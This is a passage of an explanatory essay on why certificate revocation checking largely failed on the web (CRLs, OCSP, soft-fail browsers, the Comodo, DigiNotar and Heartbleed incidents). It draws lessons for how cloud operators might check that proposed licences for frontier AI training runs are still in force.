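# Why certificate revocation checking failed on the web, and what it means for keeping AI licences current

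## What revocation is for, and what an AI licence would share with a web certificate

A web certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website, valid between two dates. Browsers depend on certificates whenever they open an encrypted connection, to an address that begins with "https". The certificate authority (CA) that issued a certificate can revoke it, which means withdrawing it permanently before it expires. For most of the web's history, browsers did not reliably detect that a certificate had been revoked.

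Some proposals for governing AI would create a similar problem. Governments would license very large AI training runs, and companies that rent out computing power would check the licence before supplying it. A regulator that suspended a licence would need to make sure those companies found out, and the companies would need a rule for what to do when they couldn't get any information about a licence's status.

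### What the signature proves

Web encryption uses pairs of keys. A website keeps its private key secret and gives its public key to anyone who connects. A browser that has the site's real public key can confirm that the machine it has reached holds the matching private key. But a public key is only a long number, and an impostor can quickly generate a pair and present the public key as a bank's. So before issuing a certificate, the CA tests whether the applicant controls the domain name, for instance by sending an email to the domain or looking for a specially prepared page on the site. It then puts the name, the public key and the two dates in one document and signs it with its own private key.

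*RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), the standard that sets the certificate format, describes a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject, the certificate's holder. Browsers come with the public keys of a limited number of certificate authorities (CAs) and can check signatures against them. Usually, a CA whose key is installed signs a certificate for a second CA, which signs the website's certificate, and the browser checks each link in this short chain.

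A signature that passes this check proves only that whoever controlled the CA's private key approved exactly this text, since changing a single character would make the check fail. If the CA also did its job, the name and the key belonged together on the day it signed. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, likewise describes a certificate as attesting that the subject met the CA's criteria at some moment in the past. Later events don't change the signature, so if a thief copies the website's private key a week after issue, the certificate still passes the check.

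The CA also cannot take the document back. Anyone can check the signature and the dates without help, so, as Cooper notes, certificates can safely travel over untrusted networks and sit in unsecured storage. This makes them easy to distribute, but it also means that copies end up in many places. As APNIC points out, a CA changes almost nothing by deleting a revoked certificate from its own servers, because the website presents its own copy.

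### Why issuers withdraw certificates

A stolen key is the classic reason to revoke a certificate. In April 2014, site owners worried that outsiders had obtained their private keys through the Heartbleed bug, a flaw in encryption software that many web servers ran. Many replaced their keys and certificates as a precaution. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, explains that replacement alone did not protect them. CAs at the time typically issued certificates for several years, so the old ones remained valid, and anyone who had the old key could go on using the old certificate.

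Sometimes a CA revokes certificates because of its own mistake. Let's Encrypt, a free CA run by the nonprofit ISRG, revoked about two million certificates in January 2022 after finding a technical error in its validation process, according to ISRG's annual report (2025). A mistake of this kind means the CA vouched for websites without doing the checks it was supposed to do, but it does not show that any of them were impostors.

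A CA may also revoke a certificate because its holder is no longer entitled to it. A court may take a domain name away from its registrant, or a customer may break the CA's terms. The reason can also be political. In March 2022 the CA Thawte revoked certificates for some Russian bank domains, and APNIC's *What's going on with certificate revocation?* (2022) relays speculation that this was part of a sanctions action. If so, Thawte revoked them because it was no longer willing, or no longer allowed, to vouch for the holders, and the keys and original checks may have been sound.

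The *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of CAs and browser makers, give a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that someone has compromised the key or that its check of the domain was unreliable. The limit is five days for misuse, broken terms or a lost legal right to the name. Short-lived certificates, which expire within days, are exempt. The CA must publish a revocation, but the rules don't require browsers to check for it. The section on revocation checking by those who rely on certificates reads "No stipulation", followed by a note that they should check.

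Even a browser that checks whether a certificate has been revoked may not learn why the CA revoked it. Roughly half of all revocations carry no reason code, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, a 2025 account of the revocation system in the Firefox browser. Some of those probably involve security problems that the certificate's owner preferred not to disclose. Mozilla concludes that a browser cannot safely pick out the revocations that involve a security risk and ignore the rest.

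### Genuine, unexpired, still in force

The verifier is the party that decides whether to accept a certificate; on the web, this is the browser. Cooper lists three separate checks: the signature must verify, which shows that the certificate is genuine; the current time must fall within the validity period; and the certificate must not currently be revoked, that is, withdrawn by the issuer since signing.

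A verifier can easily check a certificate's signature and dates offline, using only the certificate, the CA's public key and a clock. The certificate can't show whether it has since been withdrawn, so the verifier needs recent information from the issuer. Mozilla describes two basic ways to get it. The browser can ask an authority about each certificate as it encounters it, or keep a frequently updated list of revoked certificates.

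A browser that doesn't check for revocation can go on accepting a revoked certificate for months. Suppose a CA issues a certificate for 200 days, the longest that the CA/Browser Forum has allowed for new certificates since March 15, 2026. On day 10 a thief copies the private key, and on day 11 the CA revokes the certificate. A browser that checks only the signature and the dates will still accept the certificate when the thief uses it, until day 200, 189 days after the revocation. The exposure window is the longest time that a verifier can go on accepting a certificate after it is revoked. For a browser with no revocation information, that is the certificate's whole remaining lifetime, however promptly the CA acted.

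Revocation can't be undone. A CA that wants to restore trust issues a new certificate with a new serial number. Suspension, a withdrawal that the issuer can later lift, is a separate status and probably a better fit for a regulator that is still investigating.

### The proposed AI licence

No international AI licence exists, but proposals describe one as an official permission to carry out a very large training run, the long computation that produces a frontier AI model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulation could require cloud operators to withhold computing power for a run above a set size until the developer proves that it has taken the required steps, such as obtaining approval. Other designs put the check in the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the device would require a cryptographic licence,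 which an authority would grant after some kind of audit and could withdraw by declining to renew it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a similar scheme, in which a chip slows down or stops once its signed authorisation lapses.

If a cloud operator checks the licences, the parts of the system correspond fairly closely to those of the web. The operator uses a registry, a service that records whether each licence is valid, suspended or revoked, much as a browser uses the revocation data that a CA publishes.

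| Role | On the web | For an AI licence, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certificate authority | Licensing authority |
| Record of withdrawals | The CA's revocation data | Registry |
| Holder | Website | AI developer |
| Verifier | Browser | Cloud operator |
| What the verifier decides | Whether to open the connection | Whether to supply computing power |

The same three questions apply to an AI licence. An operator could check the authority's signature and the licence's dates with ordinary cryptography, but it would be harder to check whether a genuine licence is still in force. Heim and colleagues rate removing a customer's access as highly feasible and note that operators already do it widely. However, an operator would lack a dependable way to learn when to do it.

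AI licences would probably be revoked for a different mix of reasons than web certificates. A stolen web key is dangerous because the thief can pose as the site to strangers. A stolen licence looks less useful, at least where the operator has verified who its customer is, which Heim and colleagues also want. An authority could still issue a licence by mistake, for example if a developer gave it false safety evidence. But usually the reason for revocation would be that the holder was no longer entitled to the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a developer that has violated some regulation.

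### Where the likeness stops

The most obvious difference is scale. Billions of people rely on encrypted web connections every day, according to Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)*, and news of a revocation has to reach the browser on each of their devices. Heim and colleagues observe that there are far fewer cloud operators able to host frontier training than there are banks, and they list nine as the most notable very large operators. A licensing authority could know every verifier personally and contact each one by telephone, which no CA can do with browsers.

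AI licences would also be far fewer than web certificates. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, counted over 900 million valid web certificates in November 2024 and over 8 million revoked ones, or roughly one revoked for every 110 valid. Let's Encrypt alone issues ten million certificates on some days. Only a small number of firms can afford to develop frontier models, so even with a separate licence for each large run, the complete list of licences and their status would fit in a small file. Much of the engineering in web revocation dealt with the volume of data, a problem an AI registry would mostly avoid.

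The incentives are worse for AI licences, though. When someone steals a website's key, the certificate holder is the victim. It wants the certificate revoked, usually requests this itself, and wants every browser to receive the revocation at once. The attacker is an outsider who has to get between the browser and the real site. A developer whose licence the authority has suspended may want the operator never to find out, or to find out only after the run has finished. The developer is also an established customer with its own software running on the operator's machines. Some certificate holders on the web also oppose revocation, as a bank under sanctions presumably would, but the web's revocation methods were developed mostly to deal with stolen keys.

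The verifier's interests differ too. A browser ordinarily earns nothing from a website for accepting its certificate, whereas a cloud operator's customer is the licence holder, so an operator that acts on a suspension turns away revenue. Heim and colleagues put the workloads in question at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They also cite closer ties, such as OpenAI's collaboration with Microsoft and Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google. Some developers run their own data centres, which makes holder and verifier the same company. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules must cover internal use, so that a firm cannot avoid them by claiming it is not a customer. That would close the legal gap but give the firm no reason to check whether its own licence had been suspended.

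### When no answer comes

A verifier checking a document's status may find it listed as good in the issuer's record, find it listed as withdrawn, or get no usable answer. Verifiers need a rule for the last case. The two basic rules are soft-fail, which ImperialViolet defines as accepting the certificate when no answer is available, and hard-fail, which it defines as rejecting it. Engineers also call these "fail open" and "fail closed". Under either rule, a verifier should refuse a document that the record shows as withdrawn.

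Soft-fail can happen, for example, when a traveller connects to hotel Wi-Fi. The hotel's login page uses a certificate, but the network blocks everything else until the guest logs in, including the browser's revocation query to the CA. The browser gets no reply and shows the login page anyway.

A cloud operator that uses hard-fail might have a licensed training run due to start at midnight. If the registry is down when the operator's system queries it, the operator leaves the machines idle until the registry responds, even though the licence is genuine and has months left to run.

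## Revocation lists and online status checks: the first designs

A CA traditionally announces revocations by publishing a certificate revocation list (CRL), a dated, signed list of the certificates it has revoked that have not yet expired. Each entry gives a serial number and a revocation date, and sometimes a reason. A later design, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), lets a verifier ask the CA about a single certificate.

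### Checking a list

In April 2026 Geoff Huston of APNIC obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt for a test domain, revoked it the same day, and followed the revocation through the CA's published list. To repeat his check, a verifier would first read the list's address from the certificate. In this case the address pointed to a file named 111.crl. Cooper recommends that CAs include this address but does not require it.

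The verifier then downloads the list and checks the CA's signature on it. The signature stops an attacker from deleting an entry unnoticed, so the CA can distribute the list over an unencrypted connection. Some CAs sign their lists with a different key from the one they use for certificates. In that case the verifier has to check a second chain of certificates. Cooper notes that this can improve security but makes more work for the software.

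Every list has an issue date (thisUpdate) and a date by which the CA will have issued the next list (nextUpdate). A verifier can treat the list as current between those two times. The CA issued Huston's first copy at 01:42:43 GMT on April 22 and promised the next by 01:42:42 on May 1, one second short of nine days later.

Finally, the verifier looks for the certificate's serial number among the list's 1,562 entries. If the number is there, the verifier should reject the certificate. If it isn't, the CA had not revoked the certificate when it made the list, but this doesn't show that the certificate is still in force. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, trace most of the difficulty of revocation to this gap. To conclude that a certificate is not revoked, a verifier needs information about revocations that is complete and,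 because new ones keep arriving, up to date. Nobody can deliver perfectly current information to every verifier on a large network, so verifiers have to settle for recent information.

Suppose Let's Encrypt had revoked a certificate at 02:00 on April 22, 15 minutes after a verifier downloaded its revocation list. The verifier could keep using that copy until May 1 and accept the revoked certificate for almost nine days without breaking any rule. That is still far better than accepting it for months until it expires.

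Let's Encrypt was publishing much more often than its dates required. When Huston downloaded the file again, he got a list issued at 05:04:36 on April 23, a little over 27 hours after the first. Cooper allows this, since nextUpdate is only the deadline for issuing the next list. But a verifier that has saved the first list can't tell from it that a newer one is out. An attacker who controls the verifier's network connection could keep supplying the April 22 list until May 1, because its signature and dates would still pass. Publishing more often doesn't protect a verifier that has never seen a newer list from this attack, so the exposure window depends on nextUpdate.

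A verifier that has already seen a newer list can do better, because each list has a number that rises with every issue. (Let's Encrypt's number is the time of issue, counted in billionths of a second since the start of 1970.)

The April 23 list included Huston's own certificate. After waiting 48 hours, he opened the test site in Firefox, Chrome and Safari, and all three accepted the certificate. The CA had published the revocation correctly, but browsers don't normally download the CA's list when they open a connection. According to APNIC, downloading and searching the list takes too long.

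### Delta lists and partial lists

A verifier checking one certificate doesn't need the other 1,561 entries, and some CAs' lists have grown far longer than this one. Cooper describes two ways to reduce the download.

A delta list contains only the changes since an earlier complete list. Suppose a verifier holds complete list 40, and the CA publishes delta list 44, covering every change since complete list 38. The verifier can combine the two because its own list is at least as new as list 38. The result is equivalent to complete list 44 and takes its dates from the delta. If the delta covered only the changes since list 42, the verifier would first need a newer complete list, because it would be missing any changes between 40 and 42. A delta list doesn't shorten the exposure window by itself, but a CA can publish small files more often. Cooper does not require verifiers to support delta lists,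 so a CA that uses them must still publish complete ones.

The other way is to split the list. The CA divides its certificates into groups, keeps a separate list for each, and puts the address of the right list in each certificate. The file name 111.crl suggests that Huston's list was one of a set. Splitting introduces a new risk. A revoked certificate appears only on its own group's list, so an attacker could hide the revocation by giving the verifier another group's list, validly signed by the same CA. Each partial list therefore includes a signed description of its scope, which the verifier can compare with the address in the certificate. Software that can't interpret the description must find another list or treat any certificate missing from this one as having unknown status.

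The format also lets a CA split its list by reason, with stolen keys on one list and routine revocations on another, but Cooper recommends against it. A certificate that includes list addresses must still point to at least one list that covers every reason.

### Asking about one certificate

OCSP lets a verifier ask about a single certificate instead of downloading a list. The current standard, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), gives large stock trades and high-value transfers of funds as cases where a periodic list may not be timely enough. The verifier sends a short request containing the certificate's serial number and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the issuing CA's name and public key. The key is included because two CAs may choose the same name.

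A server called a responder sends back a signed reply. The CA can sign replies itself or delegate the job by issuing the responder a specially marked certificate. Delegation means that the CA doesn't have to keep its main key on a busy public server, but the verifier then needs a way to check whether the CA has revoked the responder's certificate. A CA can mark that certificate as exempt from revocation checking. If it does, anyone who steals the responder's key can sign false replies until the certificate expires, so Santesson and colleagues suggest giving such certificates a very short life.

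The reply to an online status check is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Revoked" means the verifier should reject the certificate. "Unknown" means the responder has no information about the certificate, usually because it doesn't serve the certificate authority that issued it, and the verifier may try another source, such as a certificate revocation list.

According to Santesson and colleagues, a "good" response means, at a minimum, that no unexpired certificate with the requested serial number is revoked. It does not necessarily mean that the CA ever issued such a certificate. A responder that works only from the CA's revocation list answers "good" for any serial number that isn't on the list, including one the CA never assigned. If an intruder used the CA's signing system to make a certificate and left no record of it, the CA wouldn't know to revoke it, and this kind of responder would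 answer "good".

The 2013 standard lets responders answer "revoked" when the CA has no record of issuing a certificate with that number. It leaves this optional, partly because some responders prepare their signed replies in advance and can't prepare one for every possible number.

An OCSP reply can also be days old. APNIC reproduces one from March 2022 for a certificate that Let's Encrypt had revoked on March 8. Its thisUpdate, the most recent time at which the status was known to be correct, was 16:00 on March 13, and its nextUpdate was just before 16:00 on March 20. The reply's age did no harm because the status was "revoked". But a "good" reply with the same dates would have remained usable for almost a week, even if the CA had revoked the certificate an hour after the reply was signed. The worst case in the 2026 list was nine days, so in these two examples OCSP greatly reduced the download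 but shortened the worst-case delay by only about two days.

Responders reuse replies because signatures take computing power, and a flood of queries could overwhelm a server that signed a new reply each time. The standard allows a responder to sign a reply in advance and give it to everybody until it expires. Verifiers and intermediate servers on the network can also save replies. *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) updates a slimmed-down version of OCSP meant for very large systems. Because replies are reused, an attacker can save a "good" reply and present it again after the CA has revoked the certificate, until the reply expires.

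A nonce, normally a random value that the verifier puts in its request and the responder copies into the signed reply, prevents this kind of replay. An old reply can't contain a value the verifier has only just chosen, which also means the responder can't sign replies with a nonce in advance. In APNIC's example, the request contained a nonce but the printed reply has none. Sharma (2024), in *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension*, revised the rules on the nonce's length but kept it optional. A matching nonce proves only that the signature is new. The responder may have taken the status from a list made days earlier, so the verifier still has to check thisUpdate.

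A responder can also return an error, such as "try later", but these errors are unsigned, so anyone on the network path can forge one. As Santesson and colleagues describe the protocol, a verifier should wait for an answer before accepting the certificate, and could fall back on a CRL if it can't reach the responder. Browsers mostly didn't do this. OCSP also slowed connections down and showed CAs which sites people were visiting, and both problems later became arguments against it.

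### Suspending a certificate

The certificate standards let a CA suspend a certificate by putting it on the revocation list with the reason code certificateHold. Verifiers should treat the certificate as revoked while it is listed. An OCSP responder also returns "revoked" for a suspended certificate and can give the hold as the reason.

To lift the suspension, the CA leaves the certificate off its next complete list. If it publishes delta lists, it also adds an entry with the code removeFromCRL, and verifiers then delete the earlier entry from their own copies. The CA must add this entry even if it imposed and lifted the hold after issuing the complete list that the delta updates. Otherwise, a verifier that had picked up the hold from an intermediate delta would continue to treat the certificate as suspended.

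Reinstatement has the same delay as revocation. A verifier with a saved list will keep rejecting a reinstated certificate until it fetches a new list, which could take nine days with dates like those in Huston's example. Some software may also treat the first revocation entry as final and never accept the certificate again.

The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements forbid suspension for public web certificates. Under two rules that Mozilla quotes, the reason code "MUST NOT be certificateHold", and a CA may not remove an entry from a revocation list or an OCSP response until after the certificate's expiry date. As Mozilla points out, removeFromCRL therefore has no use on the web.

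The ban on removing entries makes CAs easier to police. Where CAs can lift suspensions, an outsider who notices that an entry has disappeared can't tell whether the CA properly reinstated the certificate or restored one that should have stayed revoked. Under the Baseline Requirements, removing any entry early is a violation.

Li and Feigenbaum object to suspension because it complicates records. If revocation is permanent, a single date shows a certificate's status at any time, but with suspension an auditor needs the date of every change. Working out what information a particular verifier had at the time is harder still, because verifiers update on different schedules. Li and Feigenbaum recommend that the CA revoke the certificate and issue a new one later if it is satisfied.

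Some email certificates can still be suspended. Davidson (2022), in *Use of the certificateHold CRLreason for leaf certificates*, reports that a CA/Browser Forum working group agreed to document the use of suspension for these certificates. Members had argued about whether suspension was appropriate, and whether it worked when so little software supported it, but CAs in some regions were already using it and some other standards and regulations permitted it.

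Patchy software support should matter less for AI licences, because a handful of cloud operators could agree to handle suspensions the same way. The problem with records would remain, because someone investigating a training run would need to know whether the licence was in force on a particular day. The registry would therefore have to keep a dated record of every suspension and reinstatement.

### Who decides how fresh the evidence must be

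With both CRLs and OCSP, the CA chooses how often to publish new information. In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the MIT computer scientist Ronald Rivest argued that periodic lists were wrong because the party accepting a certificate, not the CA, should decide how recent the evidence has to be. That party runs the risk if the certificate turns out to be out of date. In his example, an electronic badge-checker on the door of a sensitive room might require proof of employment no more than a day old, which it can't get if the company publishes its revocation list once a week.

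Rivest also proposed that the holder should supply the evidence. Under the existing designs the verifier had to find it, but the holder can contact the CA just as easily and can show the same proof to several verifiers. A verifier that gets old evidence can ask for something newer and do nothing more until the holder returns. Rivest's aim was to save work, and he did not claim that the change improved security, although he thought it would make verifiers harder to overwhelm with requests. He allowed that a verifier needing absolutely current information could check online for itself.

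Rivest considers a newly issued certificate the simplest recent evidence of validity. An employee who lost their job yesterday could still show last month's certificate but couldn't get one dated today. The verifier therefore doesn't need a revocation notice. On the web, an attacker can hide a revocation from a soft-fail browser by blocking the list or the status reply. But a holder who must produce fresh proof gains nothing by blocking messages, provided the verifier refuses when the proof is missing.

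Rivest suggested dividing a certificate's life into phases. The issuer would guarantee it until one date and expect it to remain good until a later date, after which nobody should accept it. Between the two dates, a verifier with little at stake could accept the certificate, while a more careful verifier could insist on a newer one. He proposed handling stolen keys separately, through a new kind of agency. Holders would register their keys with the agency, which would collect reports of theft and issue statements that it had received none for a given key.

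Li and Feigenbaum reduce the verifier's choice to a short test. Let *t* be the current time, *f* the latest time for which the verifier has proof that the issuer still stood by the certificate, and *d* the greatest age of proof that the verifier will accept. The verifier should accept an unexpired certificate only if

*f* ≥ *t* − *d*.

A verifier that still had the April 22 list on April 28 would hold proof about six days old. If *d* were a week, it could accept a certificate not on that list, but if *d* were one day, it would have to fetch newer proof, even though the list was officially current until May 1. Setting *d* to infinity amounts to not checking for revocation. If the CA publishes only at fixed intervals, no verifier can set *d* shorter than that interval, which was Rivest's complaint about the badge-checker.

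McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied to Rivest in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, presented at a conference in February 2000. They argued that some of his objections depended on the settings he had in mind and did not apply to CRLs in general. They compared three kinds of certificate system and found that CRLs were the most efficient way to distribute revocations in some of them. They also proposed "revocation on demand", which used CRLs to provide timely information.

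According to Li and Feigenbaum, McDaniel and Rubin also disputed Rivest's claim about risk by pointing to online shopping, where the customer's browser accepts the certificate but the customer has only limited liability for a stolen card number. The merchant arguably had more at stake because it could lose its reputation. Li and Feigenbaum were not persuaded. By the time a merchant's certificate is revoked for a stolen key, most of the damage to its reputation has been done, and one more defrauded customer adds little. Customers can also lose more than a card number, for example when they log in to a bank. And whatever freshness a merchant or CA recommends, only the verifier can enforce it when deciding whether to accept a certificate.

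Li and Feigenbaum side with McDaniel and Rubin on efficiency. Lists work well when a few verifiers with good network connections each check many certificates, as when a company server authenticates employees. They work badly for shoppers' browsers, which are numerous and each check only a few certificates. Cloud operators checking AI licences would be more like the company server, and they could download the short list every few minutes if the registry published it that often.

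Rivest's rule about who sets the time limit *d* is harder to apply to AI licences. If a cloud operator accepts a suspended licence and the training run turns out to be dangerous, most of the harm falls on other people. By Rivest's reasoning, the operator is then the wrong party to choose *d*, and the licensing authority has a better claim because it acts for the public.

Li and Feigenbaum consider a similar case, in which one party bears the risk and another makes the decision. An insurer that covers a verifier's losses can't check certificates itself, but it can limit how old the evidence may be and refuse to pay unless the verifier later proves that it kept to the limit. A licensing authority could do much the same. It could require operators to keep the signed status record behind each decision to supply computing power, and penalise those that relied on records older than the limit.

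## Why browsers accepted certificates they could not check, 2009 to 2015

On March 15, 2011, an intruder got into the account of a company that approved certificate requests for Comodo, a large CA, and used it to issue nine certificates. They covered sites belonging to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Skype, and the Firefox add-ons site. Comodo noticed almost at once and revoked all nine. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), its OCSP responder was already returning "revoked" when someone first tested one of the certificates on a site in Iran.

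The revocation system had worked as designed, but browser makers didn't rely on it. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) explains that Firefox's developers wrote the certificates' serial numbers into the browser and released new versions on March 22, six days after Comodo had told them. Mozilla kept quiet in the meantime, partly because it feared that attackers who heard about the update would block that too. It later called the silence a mistake. Comodo logged only two outside queries about the certificates, both from around the attacker's address. This suggested that nobody had used them in an attack, although Mozilla acknowledged that an attacker might have blocked such queries.

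Other browser makers also released updates. The computer scientist Peter Gutmann, quoted in *SSL CA compromise in the wild* (Abalea, 2011), concluded that none of them trusted CRLs or OCSP to deal with the certificates.

Three days after the break-in, Google engineer Adam Langley tested what browsers did when they couldn't check for revocation. His program, described in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), let a browser connect to a website but answered all its revocation queries with a server error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari opened the site normally. Firefox 3.6 also opened it, but removed the special marking for extended validation (EV) certificates, which CAs issue after a stricter identity check. Chrome on Windows and Mac showed a warning symbol that it also used for a lesser fault, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it. In 2009, the security researcher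 Moxie Marlinspike had shown that an attacker could block the check more neatly by forging OCSP's unsigned "try later" error.

### Why browser makers chose soft-fail

Status queries sometimes fail at random, and a hard-fail browser would refuse to open the website each time. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) point out in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that users would blame the browser, since a less careful one would load the same page. The browser maker's reputation would then depend on servers run by dozens of CAs.

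Hotel Wi-Fi was a more predictable problem. The network blocks certificate status queries until a guest logs in, so under hard-fail the guest could not have opened the login page. Mutton (2014) notes in *Certificate revocation* that network owners could let these queries through, but he didn't expect them to do so quickly.

The third worry was about outages and attacks. On ImperialViolet, Langley imagined the CA Verisign corrupting its revocation database and needing six hours to rebuild it. If browsers used hard-fail, large parts of the encrypted web would be unreachable during that time, and site owners might hesitate to use encryption. An attacker could also take down all the sites that depended on one CA by flooding its status server with traffic, so these servers would become much more attractive targets. The CAs would have to pay for the extra capacity, and by 2014 Langley was unsure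 that they could afford it.

Google had already tried hard-fail on a small scale. In early 2011, Chrome refused the connection if a revocation check failed on a site using HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to connect to the site only over encryption. *Revocation check failures for HSTS sites* (Langley, 2011) announced that Chrome would drop this rule. Google was using or considering HSTS for several of its services, and found it unacceptable that an outage of its CA's servers could take them offline.

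Firefox had an optional hard-fail setting. Mozilla considered advising people to turn it on after the Comodo break-in, but expected that the setting could break a significant portion of the legitimate web.

### Where the attacker sits

Langley agreed that soft-fail was the only practical choice, but he also thought it was useless. He set out his argument most fully on ImperialViolet in 2014. A certificate is for one particular website, so a thief who has stolen that site's key has to intercept a victim's connection to the site to use the key. Whether soft-fail helps therefore depends on whether the thief can also stop the browser from learning that the certificate has been revoked.

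The attacker is usually near the user, perhaps running a fake Wi-Fi network in a café or working at the user's internet provider. All of the user's traffic, including the query to the CA, passes through the attacker's equipment. The attacker drops the query, so the browser gets no answer and, under soft-fail, accepts the certificate.

A government that controls the cables into and out of a country can also block status queries for everyone inside it. Langley's example is Syria trying to intercept connections to Facebook.

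By contrast, an attacker near the website's servers, or one who has tricked a domain registrar into redirecting the site's address, can intercept visitors' connections to the site but not their queries to the CA. In 2011 Langley thought revocation worked in this case, because the browser would receive a definite "revoked" response. By 2014 he had described two ways such an attacker could get around revocation.

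One way around the check is to replay an old "good" reply. The thief doesn't have to intercept the browser's query, because a web server can attach a recent OCSP reply to its certificate. A browser that receives this "stapled" reply doesn't need to ask the CA. Langley notes that site owners generally discover and correct this kind of redirection before the saved reply expires.

The other way is to get new certificates. An attacker who has taken over the site's address can pass a CA's test of who controls the domain. If the real owner finds the new certificate and has it revoked, the attacker can get another from a different CA. Each new certificate comes with a "good" reply that the attacker can keep using for days after the revocation.

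Both tricks would work equally well on a hard-fail browser, because it would receive a valid certificate and a valid reply. They are therefore weaknesses of revocation in general. The choice between soft-fail and hard-fail matters only when the attacker can block the query, and in that case Langley's argument is hard to fault. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail checks to a seat belt that may work 99% of the time but snaps when you crash.

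The same post announced that Google planned to turn off online checks in Chrome, since they also slowed browsing and showed CAs which sites people visited. Google would instead send browsers a short list of selected revocations. It had not yet decided what to do about EV certificates, and Chrome was still checking those in 2015.

### When the attacker can't block the check

Langley makes an exception for signed software. Software makers sign their programs so that a computer can check where a program came from before running it. A criminal who steals a signing key can sign a malicious program and email it to people anywhere, but this gives the criminal no control over their networks. Their computers can normally still check with the CA and find that the certificate has been revoked. The criminal could block that check only by also intercepting their traffic, which is far harder. A soft-fail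 check is therefore worth having, even though a few attackers could defeat it.

There are similar cases on the web. Mutton mentions a CA revoking the certificate of a deceptive domain such as paypol.com. A fraudster who owns that domain doesn't need to intercept traffic, because victims reach the site by clicking a link. Their browsers can contact the CA and learn of the revocation, at least after any old "good" reply that the fraudster has stapled expires. Langley starts from the premise that the attacker must be able to intercept traffic, which is true of someone impersonating another site but not of someone misusing their own certificate.

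For other uses of revocation, it matters a great deal whether the party that wants a withdrawn document accepted can cut the verifier off from the issuer. A developer with a suspended AI licence would be in much the same position as the owner of paypol.com, because it would be presenting its own licence and would not normally control the cloud operator's connection to the registry. Even a soft-fail check would probably catch most suspended licences while the registry was running, although the developer would gain from an outage and might try to cause one. A developer that runs its own data centre, however, controls the connection and can disconnect it.

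### DigiNotar and the limits of a CA's records

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, dates the first entry to June 17 and the first false certificate to July 10. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one that covered every address under google.com. In August someone used that certificate to intercept Google traffic on a large scale. Queries to DigiNotar's OCSP responder came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't send queries.

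The attackers evidently let many of these queries through, and they had no reason to block them. Prins (2011) found in Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that DigiNotar had no record of the certificate's serial number, so its responder answered "good". The 2013 OCSP standard later let CAs correct this weakness. Queries about the certificate rose quickly from August 4 and continued until DigiNotar revoked it on the evening of August 29. Until then, even a hard-fail browser would have accepted it. On September 1 DigiNotar set the responder to answer "revoked" for any unknown serial number.

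A Chrome user in Iran raised the alarm on a Google forum after the browser warned of a problem with the certificate.

Revoking certificates one by one could not repair the damage. Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates, but the intruder had tampered with the records, so there might have been others. Hoogstraaten and colleagues couldn't rule out false certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. A CRL would be no use in that case, because revoking the false certificate would also revoke the genuine one.

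Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. In *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, Mozilla gave the unknown scope of the break-in as one reason, and complained that DigiNotar had revoked some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla. According to *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011), a notice from US-CERT, the US government's computer security team, Mozilla released new versions of Firefox and Microsoft also removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted CAs. This protected users who installed the updates, but DigiNotar's legitimate customers had to get new certificates from another CA.

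### Heartbleed and mass revocation

Software updates could deal with nine bad certificates or one bad CA, but not with the number of certificates that Heartbleed put at risk in April 2014. Stealing a key through the bug usually left no trace in the server's access logs, so careful owners of vulnerable sites had to assume their keys had been stolen.

Mutton counted more than 80,000 revocations in the first week. On April 16 and 17, the web security company CloudFlare revoked all its certificates from the CA GlobalSign. *Security Certificate Revocation Awareness*, from the software company Gibson Research Corporation, puts the number at just under 140,000, based on a public chart of daily revocations. Later that month, ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) reported that CloudFlare was spending half a million dollars a month to serve revocation lists.

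Even so, earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that a month after the announcement, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so. Researchers at Northeastern University point out that the certificate's owner has to do manual work to revoke it, so revocation takes hours or days at best.

A site could remain exposed even after its owner replaced its certificate and had the old one revoked. The consulting firm Accenture had used vulnerable software on one of its sites. It replaced the certificate on April 14, and its CA put the old one on a revocation list (CRL). But the old certificate, like about 4% of all valid certificates, contained no OCSP address, and Firefox had by then stopped reading CRLs. As Mutton explains, anyone who had stolen the old key could have kept impersonating the site to Firefox users until the certificate expired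 in November. Chrome users were safe because this certificate happened to be on Google's list.

### What Liu and colleagues measured

Langley had tested a few browsers on one kind of failure. Liu and colleagues examined the whole system, from the website owners who request revocations to the browsers that are supposed to act on them.

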